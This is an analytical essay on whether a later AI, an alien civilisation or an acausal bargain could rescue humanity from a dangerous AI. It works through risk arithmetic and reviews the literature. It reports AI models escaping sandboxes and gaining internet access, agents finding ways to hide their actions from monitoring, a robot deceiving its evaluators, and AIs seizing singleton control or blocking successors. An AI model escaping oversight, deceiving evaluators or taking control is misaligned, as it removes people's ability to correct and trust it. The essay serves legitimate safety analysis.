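# Could a more capable system or outside party save us from dangerous AI?

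## What can a civilisation do about a technology it cannot control, and who could help?

The makers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may prove unable to control it. If so, one hope is that somebody, or something, more capable than people will control it for them. *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), illustrates the trouble with this hope.

In one fable, a flock of sparrows imagines having an owl to help build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, an elder, wants to send scouts to find an owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Pastus replies that taming sounds very hard and that they should start by finding an egg, which will be hard enough. The flock flies off to search. The two or three sparrows who stay behind find that taming is as hard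 as Pastus said, especially because they have no owl to practise on, and they fear the others will return before they have worked out how to do it. According to The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, the author deliberately left the story unfinished because he thinks humanity is still looking for the egg.

An owl strong enough to drive off a cat is also strong enough to eat a sparrow, so the flock can't get a useful protector without the danger. Pastus wants to find an owl before learning to tame it, and he has a point, since it is hard to learn to tame an animal you have never seen. But Scronkfinkle, who wants to learn taming first, has the better argument if the flock will get no second chance once the owl is grown.

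The story of the sparrows and the owl doesn't fit AI perfectly, because an owl is born with its appetites, while developers train an AI system and so have some say in what it pursues. The sparrows can also manage without an owl. A civilisation that has already built something it can't control is in a worse position, and may be more willing than Scronkfinkle was to risk bringing in a powerful helper it hasn't learned to control.

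### Superintelligence, alignment and control

The owl in the story is a helper, the more capable party that a weaker one relies on to prevent a catastrophe. In the AI debate, the helper is usually a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, including designing new AI systems. Bostrom writes on his website that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off".

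An AI system is aligned when it pursues what the people relying on it want, and misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users would reject. Misalignment can arise without malice or a bug in the code, because developers can't write down everything they care about. They train systems on stand-ins instead, such as whether human raters approve of an answer, and a system can learn to win approval without doing what the raters intended.

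The control problem is how to ensure that a system more capable than people does not harm them. Developers can try to align the system, watch it closely, restrict what it can reach, or limit how capable it becomes. In a statement quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, OpenAI warned that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

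### Give it up, slow it down, harden, or find a helper

A civilisation with a technology it cannot control can give the technology up, slow it down, harden itself against the damage, or look for a helper, and each option has advocates.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues for stopping AI development in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who can't see the edge gains little by easing off the accelerator. The comparison is aimed at Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm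 has time to keep up.

They disagree mainly about how much slowing would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) holds that getting the risk very low takes many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so on his view a sufficient slowdown probably also needs an international agreement. A slowdown only provides more time, and someone still has to use it to solve the control problem.

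Hardening means protecting whatever the technology could damage, rather than changing the technology itself. For example, software vendors fix flaws before attackers find them, and health services stock vaccines. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* describes a "resilience ecosystem", in which power is widely distributed so that more of the world can help build it. Hardening makes sense when people can recover from the damage and learn from it, but it does much less against an attack that nobody survives.

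Hardening society's defences becomes more like looking for a helper once AI does the defending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. People can still supervise such a tool while it stays roughly at their level. If it becomes far more capable than they are, they will be relying on a helper they don't know how to control.

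### Four ways to make every AI safe

Most technical work on safety aims to make one AI system safe, by aligning or confining it. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, called such solutions local and pointed out that a perfectly safe system in one laboratory does nothing about a dangerous one in another. A global solution has to cover any AI on Earth. They sorted the global proposals into four groups, mainly by how many AI systems would exist in the end.

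Governments could try to prevent AI altogether, by banning it or making it impossible to build. Turchin and colleagues thought that only a powerful global government could make a ban on self-improving systems work, and that countries were unlikely to create one on theory alone, without a spectacular accident first. Governments could instead restrict an ingredient. The scarcest one they identified was chip factories, of which the world then had around 200, but closing them all might come too late if enough computers already exist. They also considered nuclear explosions at high altitude, which could burn out unshielded electronics across the world. But mass starvation could follow, and any civilisation that recovered could build AI again. Lesser setbacks such as recessions won't prevent AI either. The 2008 recession had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development.

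Under the **one AI** approach, the first sufficiently powerful system prevents the creation of any others. It becomes or serves a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that no rival can challenge. Only one system has to be safe, so a local solution becomes a global one. But this would require a takeover. An AI built in the United States would have to stop one in China, which international law might treat as an act of war, and a government that saw this coming might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Advanced rival systems would also resist. Turchin and colleagues concluded that a war between AIs could destroy humanity or leave it hostage, and that people should look for a better solution.

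The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a milder version, the "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep things under control while people work out how to build something better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Turchin and colleagues accept this objection for a superintelligent Nanny. They think a less capable system might be strong enough to police AI research and still weak enough for people to control, but nobody has shown that such a system is possible.

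In **a net of AIs**, many systems watch one another, and together they are more intelligent than any one that goes rogue. Turchin and colleagues compare this to an immune system holding a cancerous cell in check. The net also spreads the risk of a mistake in any one system's goals, because the other systems have different goals. But a rogue system might need only one quick local act, such as releasing an engineered virus, to kill everybody before the rest could respond. The net might also collapse into war or come under the rule of its strongest member. The competition that produces many AIs is dangerous too. Turchin and colleagues cite a model by Bostrom in which the overall risk rises with the number of competing teams.

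**Humans inside AI.** People would become part of the superintelligence, through brain implants or through "uploads", working copies of human minds that run on computers. If human and machine form one agent, there is no separate AI to align. But the problem then moves to the person at the core, whose values may not match everyone else's. A more powerful AI could also arise within the combined system and no longer need its human parts, so the system would need its own AI police. Uploading was also far out of technical reach when this proposal was written, if it is possible at all.

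Turchin and colleagues preferred AI systems of limited ability, sold widely or offered as services, which could form the basis of a global AI police. They rejected a ban as unethical, because it would forgo AI's benefits, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build would remain. Their ranking reflects the state of the field in 2019, when they did not expect a controllable self-improving AI for a couple of decades, and it is now dated. Their grouping of the proposals holds up better. It also shows how hard it is to avoid relying on something more capable than unaided people to keep the peace, since nearly every proposal outside the "no AI" group does so.

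### Three kinds of helper

The four groups are mostly limited to Earth, but a civilisation in enough trouble might look for help beyond it. Possible helpers differ in whether people can shape them and whether either side can send the other a message.

The nearest candidate to help is an AI that people build later. Its developers can choose its training, test it before they rely on it, and talk to it. But they may well use much the same methods that produced the dangerous system, perhaps in the same company and under the same time pressure, so whatever went wrong the first time could go wrong again.

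An independent civilisation elsewhere in the galaxy would be free of those particular mistakes because nobody on Earth had a hand in shaping it, but that also means nobody on Earth could make it like people. Signals could reach it, but even the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so a call for help and its answer would take over eight years.

The strangest candidate is a superintelligence that can never be contacted, either because it is too far away for any signal to arrive or because it belongs to a history that did not happen here. It could matter only through the reasoning of an AI on Earth, which might conclude that such a mind probably exists, work out what it would reward or punish, and behave accordingly. Philosophers call this kind of bargain acausal because neither party physically affects the other.

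Turchin and colleagues describe one such scheme, from Rolf Nelson. People commit now that if they ever succeed in building a friendly AI, it will simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that do not treat humans well. A real rogue AI, in a world where people failed and no friendly AI exists, then cannot be sure that it is not one of the simulations. If killing humans would gain it only a little, sparing them is the safer choice. Turchin and colleagues call the scheme a last level of defence and think it would probably work only on an AI without rivals.

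### What a helper would have to do

A helper from any of these places must meet four conditions: it must act in time, be able to stop the danger, be willing to do so, and leave an acceptable situation behind.

A rescuer would have to act before the damage became irreparable. A distant civilisation could be powerful and kind but arrive too late. Developers could also fail to train a later AI in time if the dangerous one seized the computers they planned to use.

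Whether a helper is capable enough to protect us depends on the threat. A helper far better than people at nearly everything may still lose to a slightly weaker system that has a year's head start, or to one that only needs to destroy while the helper has to protect.

A rescuer must be willing to help, which raises the alignment problem again. It has to care what happens to the weaker party during the fight and afterwards. Readiness to fight the dangerous AI is not enough, because a misaligned AI could have its own strong reasons for removing a rival.

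The last condition is where people disagree about what they would settle for. Turchin and colleagues set out five levels of outcome:

- at least one human being survives, perhaps in a "zoo"
- a group survives and may be able to rebuild to some extent
- no catastrophe happens because nobody builds advanced AI
- civilisation goes on much as now, with the benefits of AI and probably under an AI Nanny
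- a benevolent superintelligence brings about more good than people today can imagine

They count the last three as acceptable. Others would disagree, particularly about the fourth. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory, who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this, but he thought it much better than everybody dying. OpenAI's stated position is the opposite. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

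A rescue is acceptable only if all four conditions hold. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of an acceptable rescue is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Checking whether a helper is willing takes time that the emergency may not allow, and making the helper more able usually makes it harder to check.

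### Why the question is practical in late 2026

AI companies now argue in public about whether humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems. In November, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think it will, and in many cases should. Dario Amodei called turning over governance to AI "a bad idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. On 30 November, he explained why Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge. The only less bad alternative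 to a handover that he knows of is not building superintelligence.

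## When does bringing in a more capable party reduce the risk?

Calling in a helper makes sense when the helper is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than the civilisation is to escape one on its own. This depends on how trustworthy the helper is and on how bad things are without it, which is easy to overlook.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two halves fit together. The letters and numbers are an illustration and don't come from any published estimate:

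- *d* is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody calls a helper
- *r* is the chance that the helper acts decisively after a call
- *b* is the chance that its action prevents a catastrophe rather than causing one

If the helper does nothing, which has probability 1 − r, the civilisation faces the same danger as before. If the helper acts, a catastrophe follows with probability 1 − b. The risk after a call is therefore

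(1 − r)d + r(1 − b)

Subtracting d leaves r × (1 − b − d), the change in risk from making the call. The call reduces risk only if b is greater than 1 − d. A higher r, meaning a helper that is more likely to act, makes the change bigger but doesn't affect whether it is an increase or a reduction.

A civilisation with d = 0.99 has a one in a hundred chance of surviving alone, so any helper with b above 0.01 improves its prospects, but a civilisation with d = 0.2 needs a helper with b above 0.8 to benefit. Suppose this second civilisation calls a helper that is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one (b = 0.5) and has a one in ten chance of acting (r = 0.1). The risk rises from 0.20 to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. The rise is small only because the helper probably won't act, and if it were sure to act, the risk would be 0.5.

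The formula leaves out some harms. A call might use up time or computers that the civilisation needed for its own defence, even if nobody answers. b has to cover everything that follows from the rescue, including the case where the helper removes the dangerous AI and turns on people ten years later. It is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate because it depends on what the helper wants. People can't count on threats to raise b. In their responses to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself.

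The value of b also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) distinguishes extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people free in their personal lives. It counts only the first three as failures to survive, so by its definition a helper that governs humanity but leaves people to live as they like has prevented the catastrophe. OpenAI would presumably count the same outcome as a failure, since it has said it refuses to surrender control.

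### The argument that a doomed civilisation has nothing to lose

When d is 0.99, the rule is close to an argument that desperate people might find natural, that we are going to die anyway, so we may as well try the helper. Even a helper with only a 5 per cent chance of doing good would reduce the risk from 99 to 95 per cent if it acted.

The sum is correct if extinction is the worst that can happen. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne point out in *AI Safety* that a powerful AI could kill everybody but could also enslave and torture people for eternity, so the damage may have no clear maximum. Suppose the helper's failure would be k times as bad as extinction. If extinction counts as 1, the expected harm after a call is (1 − r)d + r(1 − b)k, and the call is worth making only if b exceeds 1 − d/k. Each cell of the table shows the value that b must exceed.

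| Baseline risk | Hostile outcome as bad as extinction | Twice as bad | Ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If a hostile helper would lead to an outcome ten times as bad as extinction, a civilisation facing almost certain doom needs b above about 0.90 instead of 0.01, so it has to be nearly as selective about helpers as a fairly safe one.

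The same formula can also favour calling for help when the situation is desperate. Suppose the helper's failure would be only half as bad as extinction, perhaps because it would keep some people alive in a zoo. Then k is 0.5, and the call is worth making whenever d is above 0.5, even if the helper is certain to fail in this way.

Nobody can measure k, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes that differ in whether people stay alive, whether civilisation keeps its capacities, and whether humans still have meaningful agency. These differences may not share a scale, so "ten times as bad" is a judgement about values, and two reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. But anyone who thinks some fates are much worse than extinction can't treat near-certain doom as a reason to accept an untested helper.

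The argument also needs d to be close to 1, and estimates of d vary enormously. In *AI Survival Stories*, humanity has four layers of protection:

- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research
- powerful AI turns out to have goals that don't lead it to destroy us
- people reliably detect and disable any system that does want to

Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent.

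*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows that this figure falls quickly if there are ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one, again with an even chance of failing, halves the risk to about 3.1 per cent, and adding four lowers it to 0.39 per cent. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number on the unknown ways, and so nobody can put an unconditional number on the total risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. At Grossi's lowest figure, a helper would improve the odds only if b were above 0.996, whereas if doom is almost certain, a b close to zero could be enough.

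Overestimating d can greatly increase the risk. Suppose a civilisation believes its risk is 0.99 when it is really 0.2, and so accepts a helper with b = 0.1. If that helper acts, the risk rises from 0.2 to 0.9.

### When the reserve helper fails along with the first defence

A civilisation might try to control its AI first and call a helper only if that fails. This gives the helper no chance to do harm in the cases where control works. But when control fails, whatever defeated it may also defeat the helper.

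Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and nobody knows which. If it is hard, each of two lines of defence fails with probability 0.9. If it is easy, each fails with probability 0.05. On average, each line fails 47.5 per cent of the time. If the failures were independent, both lines would fail 0.475 × 0.475 of the time, or about 23 per cent. But both lines face the same difficulty, so the true figure is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 41 per cent.

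The gap arises because the first failure is evidence that control is hard. After it, the chance that control is hard rises from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent, and the chance that the second line works falls from 52.5 per cent to about 14 per cent. By then d may be so high that a 14 per cent chance still justifies calling on the second line. The mistake would have come earlier, if people had built the AI because they thought the second line would work more often than not.

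Grossi makes a similar criticism of the four layers. If AI becomes extremely powerful, it will probably be everywhere, and the best tool for overseeing it will be other AI. That works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. He divides methods of oversight into those that rely on aligned AI and those that don't, and gives the two kinds equal odds. Once alignment has failed, the first kind is useless, so oversight has a 25 per cent chance of working instead of 50. The overall risk rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33 per cent, but it is 50 per cent.) If some methods of oversight also depend on a ban that has already failed, the risk reaches 10.4 per cent.

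These percentages assume equal odds for possibilities one knows nothing about, a practice Grossi admits is controversial. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had also defined each layer's chance assuming the earlier ones fail, so their formula already allows for dependence between layers. Grossi objects that 50 per cent is too generous once the earlier layers have failed.

He adapts their example of a castaway who hopes for a boat from either of two companies. Suppose the second company will learn of the castaway only if it picks up an SOS or meets a boat from the first. If the first company has no boat nearby, rescue by the second depends entirely on the SOS.

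A later AI from the same laboratory resembles the second company, since it may share the flaws of the system it is supposed to stop. A helper from elsewhere would be more independent. *AI Survival Stories* considers rescue by God, aliens or the operator of a simulation, which it calls "deus ex machina". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant that such a rescue, however unlikely, might escape their main objections to oversight. But if controlling AI is hard for everyone, another civilisation may have lost control of its own.

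### Restraint as a third option

A civilisation may be able to stop or slow down instead of going on alone or calling a helper. Suppose d is 0.2 and a helper has b = 0.9 and r = 0.5. Calling the helper lowers the risk to 0.15, which is better than going on alone. But if a delay would lower d to 0.1, delaying is better than calling. The lower d also raises the standard for the helper. With d at 0.1, b must exceed 0.9, so this helper would no longer reduce the risk. A delay might also leave time to test the helper, which the civilisation could call later if it still needed to.

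Calls for restraint in 2026 range from Amodei's slowdown to Häggström's complete halt. Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case against a long wait, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

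His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability that the launch kills everybody, so the break-even risk is about 97 per cent. This result depends heavily on how much superintelligence would improve people's lives. If it extended life only from 40 years to 60, with no gain in quality, the break-even risk would fall to about 33 per cent.

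This is the nothing-to-lose argument applied to individuals. Each person's death is almost certain, so each has reason to accept a helper with a small chance of success. Humanity as a whole isn't doomed in that way, because new people replace those who die. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they are least able to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait for better odds.

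Bostrom then allows for waiting. Each year of delay costs lives but also gives researchers time to make the launch safer. If the risk today is p and falls continuously at a rate s, the wait that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Putting a starting risk of 50 per cent into the formula gives these results:

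| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In this model, the best policy is to wait longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Even so, if safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the best policy is to launch with an almost one in five chance of killing everyone.

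People who find that absurd are probably thinking of future generations, whom the model leaves out because it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future people count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) considers the choice from the standpoint of humanity's survival. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, a launch would have to wait until safety was improving by only 0.1 per cent a year. In Bostrom's model the corresponding figure is about 2.5 per cent, the rate at which individuals die.

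In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that finding the best timeline all things considered would require weighing important factors he had not covered. When a critic in the discussion of the paper objected that its standpoint shouldn't guide society's decisions, the reply was that governments and voters usually take a narrower one, since they care relatively little about foreigners, let alone people who might live in future millennia. Governments may behave this way, but that is a weak reason to think they are right.

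The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the dangerous system itself to study. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, with little progress after that. A pause is most useful at the start of this period and should usually last months or a few years. In some cases, he finds, it is better to hurry towards the capability so that this productive stage begins sooner. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter Import AI (2026), writing that a slowdown might make sense at the very end but is risky.

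Bostrom's advice depends on people being able to study the finished system safely before launch, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 casts doubt on that. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither model was on general release, so part of the danger came before any launch.

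OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes.

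A short pause can evidently be enough to find and close holes in a security system, but 11 days is very little time to work on the harder problem of what goals the models have. In Bostrom's model, if safety improves by 10 per cent a year, 11 days would reduce a 50 per cent risk to about 49.8 per cent. Anthropic also made the decision to delay its next model on its own. Bostrom calls this kind of pause "burning lead", because a company in front gives up some of its advantage to take extra precautions. He finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement regime and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It would also be short for that reason, since he estimates the leading company's advantage at a few months.

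Governments could impose longer pauses, but Bostrom lists many ways these could backfire. Work might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI leaps ahead when it ends. A pause imposed too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to try again when it would help. He also fears a temporary measure could become permanent, although someone who puts the risk as high as Yudkowsky and Soares do would welcome that.

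Grossi adds that an attempted ban could lower the chance of controlling AI later. He suggests that funding for nuclear power research collapsed after accidents such as Chornobyl, and the world kept older, less safe reactors. If a ban on AI also cut research funding and somebody built a powerful system anyway, people would have outdated tools for controlling it. But this argument assumes that the ban cuts funding for research into control, and a government could keep funding that research while restricting the training of larger models. For a civilisation that can do this, there is a good case for trying restraint before any helper whose b is unknown, though restraint is much less useful once a dangerous system has already escaped.

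### Does the hope of rescue make people take more risk?

So far we have assumed that the prospect of a helper doesn't change d, the baseline risk. But people who expect a rescue may take risks they would otherwise avoid, which economists call moral hazard. With a baseline risk of 0.2, a good helper with b = 0.95 and r = 0.5 lowers the risk to 0.125 if nobody changes their behaviour. But if developers rely on the helper and push ahead until the baseline reaches 0.4, the risk with the helper is 0.225, which is higher than the original 0.2. The helper leaves us worse off if its prospect raises the baseline above 0.35.

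The margin is much smaller for a helper that seldom acts. With r = 0.1 instead of 0.5, the benefit disappears once the baseline rises from 0.20 to about 0.22. With moral hazard, r no longer affects only the size of the change, as it did in the earlier result. If people grow careless, even a trustworthy helper can do more harm than good when it is unlikely to act.

Developers have an incentive to behave this way. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in AI safety. A developer won't release a system that is very likely to cause a disaster, because the disaster would hurt the developer too, and a very safe system is mostly harmless. In between are systems safe enough for the developer to profit from but too dangerous for everyone else, who bear most of the damage. Suppose a developer would release a system at any risk below 50 per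 cent, while society would accept only 5 per cent. Safety work that cuts the risk from 60 to 30 per cent would then lead the developer to release a system with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of keeping it in the laboratory. Belief in a helper could have the same effect without making the system any safer. Binder also warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk, because selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

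People may also misjudge the danger, which Guest and colleagues call the "false sense of security" problem. A system can look aligned without being so. For example, a robot that was meant to grasp an object fooled human evaluators by putting its hand between the object and the camera. Methods that work on today's systems may fail on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot without using available techniques to improve its behaviour. Its blatant misbehaviour alerted people to the problem and did little harm, whereas a well-behaved chatbot might have falsely reassured them. Some companies may also do safety work mainly to look responsible. A helper that quietly deals with minor incidents could similarly mislead people, because they would no longer see how often things go wrong.

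Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this line of thought much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so whoever hands it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Their argument about AI runs as follows:

1. Sooner or later there will be a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
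2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure to a time when AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, so they shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

A helper that held off the early accidents would be a very large supply of chalk.

An optimist can reply that safety may improve faster than the danger grows, preventing a catastrophe. In one version, AI itself helps by recognizing that AI is heading toward catastrophe and destroying computer technology, including itself. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and machines, and that protection requires precision that destruction doesn't. Even if AI strengthened both equally, the danger would sometimes be ahead, and at high levels of power one such period could be enough for a catastrophe.

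Others reply that people could limit the harm from a failure instead of preventing it, as a safety net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues think this is even harder than prevention, since nobody can bring back the dead, but they accept that a measure that does both may be worth having. Their example is a set of handles fixed to the mountain, which help the climber avoid falling and which she can also grab if she falls.

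One could also argue that people learn from accidents. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. Their comparison seems weakest here. A climber who falls is back on the ground, but after an AI accident the chips, methods and trained models still exist, and developers may continue from where they were. If they do, allowing a small accident means that people die and the later danger remains as large as before. The argument works only if early accidents make people stop, or at least become much more careful.

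How certain failure is also matters a great deal. If chalk lets a climber get higher and gives him one chance in three of reaching a safe ledge, handing it over may be right or wrong, depending on how much worse a high fall is than a low one. The same reasoning applies to a helper with a real chance of ending the danger permanently, but not to one that would merely postpone it.

*AI Survival Stories* contains a more careful version of the argument. In its scenario, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a few years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't conclude that people should allow such accidents, because a given accident may do almost nothing to bring about a ban. They would rather see safety researchers work to turn accidents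 and near misses into support for one. OpenAI's escapes in 2026 are a weak test of whether that can happen, since they were far less serious than the loss of a city. They led to pauses, but the second was over in 11 days.

Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is very valuable overall, and they propose ways to reduce its side effects. Outside auditors could check how safe a system is, regulators could block releases that expose the public to more risk than it would accept, and developers could keep the ability to withdraw a system after release. The same precautions would make sense when a more capable party might step in to help. A regulator could, for example, judge each new system as if no help were coming, so that the promise of help didn't lower the standard it had to meet.

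## Could a later AI stop an earlier one that is already dangerous?

Suppose a dangerous AI system has escaped its makers' control. It runs on computers that they can't switch off, and it is gathering more. A laboratory is about to finish a stronger system, and people hope to use it to stop the first one. The later system would have to exist before the damage became irreversible, find the earlier one, get permission to act, and defeat it without destroying what people wanted to save.

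### A race between two growth rates

An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that, on some measure, the capability of the newest AI doubles every four months. A system that appears a year after the escape, or three doublings later, is then 8 times as capable as the escaped one. Suppose too that the escaped system's resources, such as computers and money, double every two months as long as nobody opposes it. Those resources have doubled six times by the time the later system appears, so they have grown 64-fold.

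The simplest way to compare the two systems' strength is to multiply each one's capability by its resources. If the escaped system starts with one unit of each and never becomes more capable, its strength after a year is 64. The later system has a capability of 8, so it needs more than 8 units of resources to be stronger. After t months, the later system needs more than 2^(t/2) ÷ 2^(t/4), or 2^(t/4), units of resources.

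| Months after the escape | Later system's capability | Escaped system's resources | Resources the later system must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 18 | 23 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 64 | 4,096 | 64 |

At these rates, waiting for a more capable helper is a mistake, because the escaped system's resources grow faster than the helper's capability. Waiting would help only if capability doubled faster than those resources did.

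A later system that also starts with a single unit of resources is weaker than the escaped one at every date in the table. It does much better with society's support. If the escaped system starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's computers, it holds 0.64 per cent of them after a year and about 41 per cent after two. If people gave the later system 1 per cent of the computers that remained, it would be about 12 times as strong as the escaped one after a year, but slightly weaker after two.

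None of this measures power in a real conflict. A system that scores eight times as high on some test isn't eight times as likely to find a hidden copy of another program. Some tasks need a minimum level of skill that extra computers can't replace, while others, such as replacing the machines in a hospital network, take days however clever the system in charge is. The example also assumes that the escaped system gains no new abilities. If it improved itself or stole a copy of the later system, it could eliminate the eightfold advantage. But stolen computers are less useful than they look, since their owners can unplug them.

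### Finding the earlier system and getting permission to act

An escaped system has good reason to disguise its activity as ordinary network traffic until it is strong enough that being detected no longer threatens it. The later system can search only the computers it is given access to, and most computers belong to companies and governments that won't readily open them to somebody else's AI. If the later system misses one copy, it may have to start the whole job again.

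The later system would need to read private networks and shut down machines, perhaps in several countries at once. People would rightly be reluctant to give those powers to a system they hadn't checked. But if the escaped system's resources double every two months, they grow by 41 per cent during a month of checking.

Turchin and colleagues' fear of a war between AIs applies even when one side means well, because a defender might do terrible damage while winning, even if it is much stronger. The escaped system could settle into computers that run power stations or hospitals, so that shutting it down would hurt the people who depend on them. A defender that cared only about winning would shut it down anyway, while one that cared about those people might hesitate, which its opponent could exploit.

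### Why an earlier AI might block its successors

The earlier system can also affect whether a successor is ever built. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI faces its own alignment problem with anything more capable than itself. He uses "fear" as a metaphor for how an AI would respond to a successor. His argument assumes only that systems pursue goals competently and so act as if they were afraid.

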